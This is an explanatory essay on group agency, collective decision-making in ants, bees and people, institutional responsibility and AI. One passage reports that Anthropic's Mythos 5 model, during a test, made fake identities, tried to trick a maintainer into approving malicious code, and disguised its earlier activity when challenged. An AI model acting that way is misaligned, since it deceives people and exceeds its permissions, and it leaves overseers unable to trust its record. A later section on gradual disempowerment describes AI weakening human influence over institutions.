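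But a procedure isn't obviously an agent, because it may have no beliefs or goals of its own even if the group's members do. Ngo's tentative solution combines three mechanisms. Members bet on what will happen in a prediction market, and its prices serve as the coalition's beliefs. They bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward it earns, which makes it costly to exaggerate how good a plan is. They settle the coalition's goals by a "random ballot", in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote.

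A random ballot avoids Arrow's theorem because it leaves the result partly to chance, and it also encourages compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob each value their own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0, and a third option at 0.8. Each can expect 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 0.8 for certain if both vote for the third option. Ngo hypothesises, but has not proved, that maximisers who bargained about how to make decisions would often arrive at something like this system.

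### A theory in which wholes and parts are alike

Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies systems made up of people and AIs, wants a theory that could describe a company and its employees in the same terms. *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) sets three requirements for such a theory. Objects at every level must be of the same type, which rules out a theory in which agents vote and produce a contract, because a contract isn't an agent. The objects must in some way represent goals and beliefs. The theory must also be able to describe real situations, including conflict between levels. For example, a company might want its employees to be more loyal, or might gain agency at their expense.

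Kulveit compares the present state of the subject to ideas about cooperation and conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of the topic. He and Ngo both draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats goals as a kind of belief. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit explains this using body temperature. The brain has a fixed prediction that the body will be warm, so a person who is cold has to act to make it true, perhaps by putting on a sweater. Kulveit says the mathematics of active inference is still unfinished.

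A reviewer of Kulveit's proposal suggested a test for when several agents count as one. A choice shows intent if some combination of beliefs and a utility function over outcomes would make it the single best choice. Suppose two players must each pick heads, pick tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each player may have intended to toss, since tossing is the best choice for someone who expects an opponent to guess and beat any definite choice. But the pair can't have intended both tosses together, because the coins produce four equally likely outcomes, and that mixture can't be better than the best of the four. If both players pick heads, the pair could have intended that result.

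Every system maximises some utility function, but some groups fail this test because it is based only on outcomes and requires a unique best choice. The test is only a toy model, and two strangers who both pick heads would pass it.

### Whether a coalition would last

Critics of Ngo's proposal argue that rational members of a coalition would merge into an ordinary maximiser. Two agents would adopt any plan that was better for both, so they should end up with an agreement that neither can improve on without making the other worse off. Under the usual assumptions, they can reach such an agreement by maximising some weighted sum of their utilities. When several would do equally well, they can choose one with a single coin toss and then maximise that.

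Even the cake example looks less troubling on this view. Suppose one unit of flour makes two cakes for whichever of Alice and Bob is easier to bake for and one cake for the other, and neither yet knows who that will be. If each bakes alone with one unit, each can expect 1.5 cakes. If they pool their flour and bake only for the easier one, they make four cakes, so each can expect two. Both should welcome an agent that cares only about the total number of cakes.

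Ngo accepts the reasoning but thinks it depends on unrealistically perfect bargaining. Alice and Bob would both have reason to misstate how hard their cakes are to make. Bob would want to leave once he learned that he would get nothing. One of Alice's friends might sell the coalition cheap pies that only Alice can eat, which would divert Bob's flour to her.

Another objection is that members might pick one of themselves at random to be in charge. Ngo replies that this would waste most of what they could gain by cooperating. He grants that coalitions are unstable in the same way as countries, which can fall into dictatorship, but argues that dictatorships tend to lose out to other countries. A critic answers that democracy has been dominant only since about the eighteenth century, and might not survive once machines can do most people's jobs.

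Ngo also concedes that the two kinds of agent would become alike if they were good enough at planning. The chess program Stockfish can ignore every rule of thumb because it calculates so many lines of play. Ngo thinks an agent would have to plan in the real world about as precisely as Stockfish does in chess before it could safely do without internal critics who see things differently.

The critics are probably right about groups whose members know each other's preferences and can enforce any agreement, but Ngo is probably right about most real groups, whose members can do neither. List's three conditions for agency don't require a single utility function, so a council that divides decisions among its members could still have beliefs and goals and act on them. But it needs some way to keep those decisions from undoing each other, and researchers can test how well real groups manage this.

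### Ant colonies and decoys

When the two council members changed their minds about the dictionary, it affected the choice between the other two projects. Experimenters look for a similar effect in animals by adding a "decoy", an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. If the animal gives each option a fixed value, adding a decoy shouldn't make it switch between the original two, but people and many animals do switch.

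*Temnothorax* ants prefer dark nests with small entrances. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies had to choose between a dark nest with a large entrance and a brighter nest with a small one. The colonies split about equally. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest like the bright one but even brighter, which might have made the original bright nest look good by comparison. The decoys had no effect on the colonies' choices.

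Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave this kind of choice to isolated ants and to whole colonies. The isolated ants changed their preference between the two nests depending on which decoy they had met, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without a decoy. A group can therefore have more consistent preferences than any of its members would have alone.

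This is probably because no ant in the colony has to compare the nests. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* reproduces the colonies' behaviour with a simple model in which each ant inspects a nest, accepts or rejects it, and recruits others if she accepts. Ants accept better nests more often, so those nests gain ants faster, and once enough ants have gathered in one nest, they carry the rest of the colony there. A lone ant has to visit several nests herself, so the decoy can influence her. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* simulated groups of simple yes-or-no deciders and found that a third, inferior option changed some individuals' choices but not the group's.

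Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) note in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* that colonies also suffer less than single ants from "choice overload", in which decisions get worse as options multiply. Colonies use their time better too. When two nests are similar, it makes sense to decide quickly, since a mistake does little harm. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that colonies do so, whereas single ants (and people) take longer.

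Colonies are better than single ants at telling apart two nearly identical nests, but worse at choosing when one nest is plainly better, as National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* reports. One likely reason is that recruitment can build up a crowd at the worse nest before many ants have seen the better one. A colony's priorities can also change. In *Ants adjust attribute weights according to prior experience*, colonies that had lived among nests differing mainly in one feature later gave that feature more weight. A colony tested before and after such an experience might seem inconsistent when it had only learned from it.

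These results don't show how a group can escape Arrow's theorem, because a nest that suits one ant suits the rest, even though the ants have seen different things. The language council's members can all know the same facts and still want different things. Colonies have conflicts of that kind too, but over who breeds rather than where to live.

### How a swarm avoids deadlock

Even a group with a common interest can fail to decide. In spring, a honeybee queen and several thousand workers leave their hive and hang in a cluster while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a good cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, which sends other scouts to inspect the site. If two sites attract equal support, the swarm may never take off, or may begin to break up in the air.

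Seeley et al. (2011) found that scouts also send a signal that stops others from dancing. The sender butts her head against the dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. In close-up recordings of 40 dancers, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals. On average, they stopped dancing 36 seconds after the first one. A single signal seldom had an immediate effect.

To find out which scouts were stopping which, the team took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest sites and offered each a pair of identical boxes. They painted scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. While a swarm was still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. After it had chosen, the signals came from both colours roughly in proportion to their numbers (185 and 210), and so ended nearly all the dancing before take-off.

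As a check, Seeley et al. gave two more swarms only one box. During the decision, 26% of 38 dancers in these swarms received stop signals, compared with 66% of 74 dancers in the swarms with two boxes. Four swarms is a small sample, but the difference between 213 and 24 is too large to be due to chance in which scouts were present.

The team then modeled the signals' effect mathematically. In an earlier model, where scouts persuade each other to switch directly from one site to the other, two equally good sites lead to permanent deadlock. The same happens if scouts stop any dancer they meet, or if they stop only rivals but rarely. Once they stop rivals often enough, any small lead grows, and the swarm settles on one of the two sites at random. If one site is sufficiently better, the swarm settles on that one. Some models of decisions in primate brains work the same way, with groups of neurons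 inhibiting each other as rival scouts do.

The swarm settles on one choice and keeps to it, which the language council couldn't do by majority vote. Its choice between equally good sites is arbitrary, but that doesn't count against its agency, since a person choosing between two identical tins of soup also has to pick one arbitrarily.

### Moving a T through a maze

In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave the same puzzle to ants and people, working alone or in groups. They had to move a large T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The obvious moves fail, and the load fits through only after an indirect series of turns.

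Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) describes an experiment in which ants and people moved a load through a maze. The longhorn crazy ants, about 3 mm long, mistook the load for food and tried to bring it home. They worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People worked on larger copies of the maze, alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. Some human groups weren't allowed to speak or gesture and wore masks and sunglasses, so they could communicate only by pulling on the load, much as ants do.

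Giancotti, in *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, gives the success rates:

| Solvers | Result |
|---|---|
| Single ants | Very few ever succeeded |
| About 7 ants | About half succeeded eventually |
| About 80 ants | All succeeded eventually |
| One person | About 60% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| People in silent groups | About 17% succeeded in under 13 attempts |
| People in groups that could talk | About 75% succeeded in under 13 attempts |

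The rows for ants and people use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable. On average, people did better than ants, but the best groups of ants beat the worst groups of people.

Although no ant understood the maze, a large group could get the load through it. In the model that Dreyer and colleagues fitted to the ants' movements, a newly arrived ant pulls toward the nest for about ten seconds and then pulls whichever way the load is already going. With 80 ants, no newcomer can change the load's direction alone, so the load keeps moving, slides along a wall and eventually reaches the opening. The load's movement works as a short-term memory that no individual ant has. In small groups, the load wanders and gets stuck in the same places.

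In the silent human groups, the first people to pull effectively decided the move by majority vote, and everyone else quickly joined in. These groups tended to choose the most obvious move, which was usually wrong. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people gave up their own opinion for the one they expected others to have, so a group could act in unison on a plan that few of its members thought best. Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing each attempt and avoided this, but Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* concludes that they did about as well as their average member and no better than their best.

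In 2026, the same laboratory reported that large groups of ants had little advantage in easy mazes but a considerable one in hard mazes. The researchers warned against calling this a true hive mind, according to Popular Science. The experiment shows that a group can keep to one course of action without any member intending it, but the researchers' caution is reasonable because each ant individually had the goal of reaching the nest. The silent human groups also kept to one course of action, which made them worse at the task.

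### Groups in economic games

In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed economists' experiments comparing people who decide alone with small groups who decide together. They concluded that groups come closer to the predictions of game theory than individuals do. Conversable Economist's *Are groups more rational than individuals* (2012) describes several of their examples.

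In one game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to half the average of the others' numbers. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so 25 is a good choice. But if they have all worked that out and choose 25, 12 is better, and if they choose 12, 6 is better. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other choose 0. Groups pick lower numbers than individuals, which suggests that they reason roughly one step further.

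Another test describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In early research, 85% of individuals chose it anyway. Pairs and groups of three made the mistake less often.

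Groups do less well than individuals in games that reward trust, where pursuing their own money more consistently can leave them with less of it. Suppose one player has £10 and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples what the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. If the first sends everything and the second returns half, both finish with £15. A purely selfish second player would return nothing, so a first player who expects this sends nothing, and they finish with £10 and £0. Groups send less than individuals do and return less.

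These experiments give limited support to List's comparison between firms and the textbook maximiser. The members of each group normally shared its winnings, so they had little to disagree about except the best way to win. A small group with a common interest can correct its members' mistakes in reasoning, but the games don't test whether a group whose members want different things can form a stable goal.

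### How much coherence is enough

If agency required perfectly consistent preferences, the 85% who got the question about Linda wrong would not be agents, and neither would anyone whose choice between two phones has ever depended on whether a third, overpriced model was on sale. People's own aims also conflict. Kulveit observes that some people handle this with something like an internal dictatorship, in which one motive suppresses the rest, while others look for a compromise that satisfies each motive well enough. We still count both kinds of people as agents, so it would be unfair to deny that a company is one merely because its board sometimes contradicts itself.

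A group still needs some coherence, because attributing goals to it explains nothing unless its preferences are stable enough for us to predict what it would do in different circumstances. The three-member council has no stable preference among the school, the radio station and the dictionary, but it may have clear preferences about other things, such as keeping the language alive and staying within its budget. Similarly, a person can be inconsistent about diets but reliable about paying the rent. It is therefore better to ask which matters a group has consistent goals about than whether it is coherent overall.

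How a group responds once an inconsistency is pointed out also matters. Suppose the treasurer tells the council that it has spent £3,000 to end up with the same school. If the council changes its rules to prevent this from happening again, and keeps to them after its members have changed, the mistake looks like that of an agent managing its affairs badly. If it goes on paying the ministry to switch projects, we can explain its behaviour only by looking at who voted for what.

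Groups can pass this test, and on some tasks they are more consistent than their members. But consistency isn't enough for agency. If the council broke every cycle by giving its chair the final say, it would be like a company under one person's control, and the chair's preferences would explain its decisions better than any goals of the council's own.

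## Who holds agency when an institution acts

If a council's chair settles every dispute, the chair's goals explain what the council does. In most institutions, it is less clear whose goals explain the outcome. Suppose a hospital starts sending patients home a day earlier. There are four possible answers to who made this change: the leaders, such as the hospital's director; the members, meaning the doctors and nurses who decide when each patient is ready; the hospital itself, as List and Pettit would allow; or nobody in particular, because the change came from many small decisions that no one was directing.

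### Replacing the leader, the members or the rules

We can compare these answers by asking whether the outcome would have changed if the hospital had changed only its director, only its staff, or only its rules and roles.

| Answer | Who or what holds the agency | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The leaders | The director | Under another director, with the same staff and rules, patients would have stayed as long as before |
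| The members | The doctors and nurses | With other staff, under the same director and rules, patients would have stayed as long as before |
| The institution | The hospital | Other directors and staff would have done the same, other rules would have led to something else, and the hospital would have tried another way to free beds if this one had failed |
| Nobody in particular | No one | Several small changes could each have prevented it, but neither the hospital nor anyone in it was trying to bring it about |

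The last condition for the institution matters because an outcome can depend on rules without being anyone's goal, as traffic flow depends on road layout. Suppose many of the patients sent home early fall ill again and return, and the hospital's committees then pay for nurses to visit people at home, which keeps the beds free. If the committees would have done this under any likely director, freeing beds looks like an aim of the hospital itself.

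The result also depends on who the replacement is. If the board would have appointed someone who shared the old director's views, changing directors makes little difference, whereas a director picked at random from the town might have reversed the policy. Comparison with a random replacement shows how much power the post carries, while comparison with the board's likely choice shows how far the hospital ensures that every director uses that power in the same way.

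The answer can also depend on how we describe the outcome. The director may be the reason the hospital cut costs at all, while its rules may be the reason it did so by freeing beds. Allison's models similarly explained different parts of the missile crisis. Blame is a separate question, because a guard who beats a prisoner is guilty even if any other guard on that shift would have done the same.

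### When the blame doesn't add up

In March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show that they were open. The company had turned down captains' requests for one. List (2019) recounts in *Group Responsibility* that an inquiry found the company extremely sloppy about safety, but that no individual was found legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

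Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning that individuals deserve less blame in total than the harm seems to warrant. The ferry might have arrived safely that night with a different crew member on duty, but under the same procedures another ferry could easily have sailed with its doors open on another night.

It is tempting to conclude that the company must bear the rest of the blame. List thinks it bears some, but rejects this way of arguing for it. Perhaps morality simply leaves some harms without enough blame to go round. If an unforeseeable mix of pedestrians causes a stampede in a town centre, and neither they nor the police did anything wrong, then nobody is responsible, and it would be silly to blame "the pedestrians" as a body. To blame the ferry company, we need a separate reason to think it can bear responsibility. List proposes three conditions:

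- Moral agency: it is an agent that can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and can act on those judgments.
- Information: it has, or could reasonably get, what it needs to make those judgments.
- Free choice: it has real alternatives and controls which one it takes.

A ferry company could meet the first condition by, for example, having a safety committee with the power to stop a sailing, and the second by listening to its captains. The third condition is the most disputed. List argues that a company controls an action if its own aims and beliefs made the difference, which is the same test he and Menzies applied to causes in general. Moen would deny that a company's aims and beliefs ever make the difference.

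These conditions could let a company off too easily, because one that never considered right and wrong would fail the first condition and escape blame. List would require organisations that do dangerous work to show that they meet the conditions before they get a licence. If the ferry company didn't meet them, it should never have been running ferries. In Britain, a jury has instead been able, since 2008, to convict a company of manslaughter for the way its senior managers organised its work, even if no single manager is guilty.

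### Dividing responsibility between a group and its members

Even when a company is to blame, the people in it can be too. List holds individuals responsible for the roles they knowingly and willingly play, and distinguishes three such roles. Managers and officials enact the group's decisions. Directors, shareholders and sometimes even regulators authorise those decisions. Others design the organisation. On the ferry, the captain had an enacting role, and whoever decided that captains didn't need a warning light had an authorising one.

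List doesn't think that these individual shares must add up to the company's responsibility, the way shares of a restaurant bill must add up to the total. He quotes the philosopher Virginia Held, who argued in 1970 that if a random collection of people is responsible for something, each of them is too. She argued that this doesn't follow for an organised group. A full description of an organised group must include how it makes decisions as well as who its members are.

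One simple rule for dividing up the blame is to hold people responsible for the difference they made. Under this rule, if a board votes seven to two for something terrible, none of the seven is responsible, because the motion would still have passed six to three if any one of them had switched sides. List suggests a weaker standard, under which people bear some responsibility if their action was a necessary part of some set of actions sufficient for the result. Any five votes were enough to pass the motion, and each of the seven belonged to a set of five that would have fallen short without their vote, so all seven bear some responsibility.

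The other rule is to blame whoever voted for the outcome. But List points out that every member of a group may oppose its decision, as Pettit's three workers did. Under this rule, nobody would be responsible for such a decision. An individualist can fairly reply that the workers knew how their company combined votes and chose to take part. That reply is weaker for people who inherited a procedure and could not change it.

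### Whether citizens are party to what their state does

The international relations scholar Toni Erskine argued in 2001 that states can be "institutional moral agents". A state qualifies if, among other things, it has a procedure for making decisions and an identity that lasts as its members change. It can then have duties of its own, and we can blame it for neglecting them. The difficult cases are quasi-states, a term Erskine takes from other scholars for states that are recognised internationally but can barely govern their own territory.

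In *Not In Their Name* (2019), the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith considered whether a democratic state is a collective agent and whether its ordinary citizens are members of that agent. She concluded that citizens are not party to what the state does, and that the blame falls instead on people who work for the state.

These two views can be combined. Suppose a democracy starts an unjust war. On Erskine's account we can blame the state, and on Lawford-Smith's that blame does not extend to a baker who paid taxes and voted every few years. The views would conflict only if a state's guilt were automatically its citizens' guilt, which List also denies. But they suggest different remedies, since Erskine's account draws attention to what the state owes its victims and Lawford-Smith's to which officials should be held to account.

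A critic of Lawford-Smith could say that voters authorise a government much as shareholders authorise a board. Replacing one voter would almost never prevent a war, but replacing half the electorate might. By List's weaker standard, everyone who voted for the winning party helped to put it in power. But List also requires people to play their parts knowingly, and few voters can know at an election which wars the winner will start. Lawford-Smith's view is therefore most convincing about decisions that a government made in secret or had promised not to make, and least convincing about someone who voted for a party because it promised the war.

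Even citizens who bear no guilt may have to help pay reparations, since the money will come out of taxes. Fleming defended making citizens pay on the grounds of political legitimacy, not guilt.

### Whether the answer depends on where we draw the line

Perhaps none of the four answers is simply correct. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can say whether something is an agent without first making several choices that the thing itself doesn't settle. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. Each part requires a choice:

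- Boundary: if someone is holding a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Source of action: a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its own fall. In less obvious cases, the verdict can depend on which causes an analyst includes in the model.
- Goal: as with Dennett's lectern, we can attribute a goal even to a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C, so we need some principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones.
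- Adaptation: a program with one fixed response to each input does different things as its inputs change, but it never changes its rule. We can call it adaptive or not.

Abel and colleagues call a set of such choices a reference frame, and conclude that agency exists only relative to one. On this view, an observer makes no mistake in drawing the boundary around the director and seeing a person using a hospital, or in drawing it around the whole hospital and seeing an organisation with the director as one of its parts.

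Frame-dependence would dissolve the question if every frame were equally good, but Abel and colleagues don't show that. They describe the choices as arbitrary, acknowledge that they have no formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention, from Dennett, is to pick the frame that best predicts or explains what happens. But if some frames do this better than others, the choice isn't arbitrary. Frame-dependence then mostly restates the question, because we still have to compare explanations in terms of individuals with explanations in terms of groups.

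The restatement is still useful because it separates disagreements about words from disagreements about facts. Once we have defined what counts as a replacement and which outcome we mean, whether patients would have stayed longer under another director does not depend on where we draw the boundary. But when something has gone wrong, everyone involved has a motive to draw the boundary to exclude themselves. This is one reason the law fixes some boundaries in advance, for example by making employers liable for much of what their employees do at work.

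### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a girls' school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll. In late November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026), so most of what is known comes from unnamed officials.

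Officials involved in that inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from an accumulation of small decisions. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the American target list still classed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed that walls separated it from the compound by 2017. Bloomberg reported that an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

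Other claims concern the people in charge. The officials said the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack left too little time to finalise targets. They also said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian deaths, and that nobody from those units reviewed the site. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* relays a CNN report that the targeting systems carried warnings about outdated records. CNN's sources said senior commanders approved some strikes anyway, and two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

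American forces planned the attack with Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled program made by Palantir, which cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said that some personnel relied on it too much and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

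If CNN's sources are right, more careful commanders might have spared the school, which supports blaming the leaders. But the reported warnings were only that records were old. The analyst's note that the site had changed never reached the list. Connecting the two systems, or banning strikes on any outdated record until someone had rechecked it, would probably have prevented the strike under almost any commander. That supports blaming the institution's rules and roles, but it doesn't clear the leaders, who could have changed those rules and had removed some of the people who might have caught the error.

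The case also shows how an institution can meet List's information condition when the people making the decision may not. Commercial satellite images showed a football pitch and play markings, so the US military could easily have learned that a school was there, even if nobody who approved the strike knew. United Nations investigators concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

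By these accounts, the AI contributed mainly by confusing people about who was checking. Staff relied on the software for a check that its maker says it was never meant to perform. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for such errors, according to a person familiar with the matter. People can make similar mistakes without AI. O'Connor recalls that an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

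### When an AI system does what nobody asked for

In Minab, people chose the target and fired. The connection to any person is weaker when an AI system takes a harmful step on its own. Fourie describes an incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's unreleased Mythos 5 model created fake identities and tried to trick the maintainer of a software project into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed other unauthorised actions by their systems that July. Fourie observes that nobody has ascribed those actions to the companies or to the developers who set up the tests.

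To clarify what kinds of agent might be answerable, Fourie sorts agency along three dimensions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Moral agency depends on an agent's intentions and reasons. Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting, and it differs from legal personhood, since a baby has rights but can't sign a contract. The three dimensions give eight combinations:

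| | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional: an adult | Conventional: an adult who signs contracts |
| Human collective | Contested: a nation blamed for a past crime | Contested: a nation that owes reparations |
| Non-human collective | Contested: a company to blame for a disaster | Conventional: a company that can be sued |
| Non-human individual | Controversial: an AI system | Controversial: an AI system |

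Fourie thinks an AI system is unlikely to qualify as a moral agent, but suggests the law might one day treat some systems as legal agents. As they already do with companies, courts could then attach duties and liabilities to an AI system without deciding whether it has a conscience. Fourie proposes this as extra accountability, not a substitute for the responsibility of developers, owners and users.

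The incidents are weak evidence for a true responsibility gap. Someone may deserve blame even if nobody has accepted it, and List's roles include some candidates. Whoever designed a test could have limited what the system could reach, and whoever approved the test could have insisted on those limits. The case for a gap gets stronger if a system causes harm that careful designers couldn't have foreseen, which would be more like the stampede. Even then, legal agency would help victims only if the system had money or insurance to pay them. Fourie acknowledges that determining how to hold such an agent accountable would be the harder step.

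### When an institution no longer needs people

Until now, an institution could replace any of its members, but only with other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that much of people's influence over institutions depends on this. People influence companies and states deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being needed. Wages have made up about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so American firms mostly make what people want, using people's work. States need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

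If AI systems do the work and staff the security forces, and most tax revenue comes from their owners' profits, these constraints weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Voting might continue, but it would have much less effect. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law is. If the next president relied on the same systems and got the same laws, replacing the leader would no longer change much.

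This can happen without any AI system seizing power or any person wanting it. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a state may fear falling behind its rivals. Replacing one chief executive or one president wouldn't stop the process, since competitors would carry on. Of the four answers, "nobody in particular" fits this process best.

The most serious reply is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their new wealth to influence policy. They leave out feedback that slows a trend, such as people organising against it because they are losing their jobs or their say in government. Society in these scenarios therefore slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be unusual in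 the history of technology.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that pressure in one area weakens resistance in the others, since a firm that profits from replacing its workers can spend the profits on changing laws and opinions. Strikes and mass protests also depend on institutions' reliance on people, which AI would reduce. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, and a mass protest is most effective when the police might refuse to break it up.

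Much therefore depends on whether people organise early enough. Jedlička gives a reason to think they might: people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them could likewise act while employers still need them. Any protections they won would have to outlast their bargaining power. Norway offers some hope, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained a responsive one since. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so it can't show what a state would do if it didn't need its people at all.

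## How firms and states compare with a goal-directed AI

A firm that ran without people would be both a company and an AI system. Even today's companies and states resemble AI in that people create them, they pursue goals, and they do things no individual could do alone. If the resemblance is close, several centuries of experience with them could help us predict and control a goal-directed AI. Critics reply that companies lack the abilities that would make an advanced AI dangerous.

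### Companies as artificial intelligence

List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI. Many philosophers of mind hold that agency depends on how a system's states work together, whatever it is made of. On that view, agency can run on at least three kinds of hardware: biological in people and animals, electronic in robots, and social in companies and courts. Rohit Parikh had already coined the term "social software" for voting systems and other procedures that work like computer programs. The premise-based procedure in the contract case is a simple example, since it takes the judges' votes as input and produces the verdict as output.

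In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argues that corporations already meet Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent, and that they have knowledge and ways of reasoning. A company keeps some of its knowledge in databases and reports, but most of it in its members' minds and skills. It reasons through fixed business processes, or by having the relevant people check one person's proposal against the company's goals before anyone acts on it.

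Kuipers accepts that a tiny company is hardly distinct from its founders. But Apple forced out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. An individualist can answer that Jobs simply lost a power struggle with other managers. Kuipers thinks a company can also decide through such a struggle, much as groups of neurons compete until one determines what the brain does. Moen's reply about neurons applies here too, since managers have strategies of their own.

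In *Dude, you broke the Future!* (2017), the science fiction writer Charles Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He says that besides its overt goal, such as making beer or electric cars, every company has the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because without it the company will go bust or be bought by a rival. He compares this goal to that of the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its makers gave it no other goal. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing their overt goals, but sometimes they change their surroundings instead, as when carmakers lobby for laws that favour roads over trams.

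The political scientist David Runciman extends the comparison to states in *The Handover* (2023). According to a review by Blake Smith, Runciman sees the state and the corporation as two earlier "artificial intelligences" that have dominated the past few centuries. Publishers Weekly's review attributes their power to their ability to pursue purposes that outlive people and to handle more data than an individual could. But Runciman also calls them "both like and unlike AIs" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews), and he thinks AI is unlikely to dominate the world without the help of states and corporations.

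### The same test for a company and a machine

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) proposes a single test for people, AI systems and companies. Something has free will if it is an agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does, meaning that its own goals and beliefs make the difference. An adult who plans a crime normally meets all three conditions, while a sleepwalker does not. List does not try to show that any current AI system passes the test.

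List argues that an AI system can have real alternatives even if its computer follows deterministic rules, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose an AI agent has to book one of two hotels, wants a cheap room and believes that both cost the same. Many detailed states of the computer fit this description, and some lead to one hotel and some to the other. An engineer who knew the exact state could predict the booking, but at the level of goals and beliefs either hotel is possible. In the same way, a company's aims may leave open which of two equally good sites it buys, even if the state of each director's brain determines how that director votes.

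A predictable choice is still a choice. For example, List always orders a soft drink in restaurants, so friends who know this can predict the order.

Researchers can often check the third condition more easily for an AI system than for a company. They can restart the hotel agent from the same saved state, show it a different price, and see whether it books differently, but they can't rerun a board meeting with the same directors and a different company aim.

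List excludes thermostats and simple chess computers because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choice. An AI system may pass the test if it is so complex that such explanations are impractical. This is the weakest part of the test, because what is practical depends on who is explaining. If engineers discovered a simple mechanical account of a chatbot, the evidence that it makes choices would disappear even though the chatbot had not changed.

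A company raises a different difficulty because individualists can already explain much of what it does by what its members want. Nobody can explain an AI system that way because, as List points out, a group agent consists of people, but people only cause an AI system to exist, as parents cause a child to exist.

### What more people can't do

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, argues against the comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He accepts that companies far outperform individuals on work that many people can share. Boeing, for example, can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But he argues that on other tasks, a group does little better than its best member. Microsoft could have entered its strongest Go player in a 2010 tournament, but that player would still have lost to the world champion.

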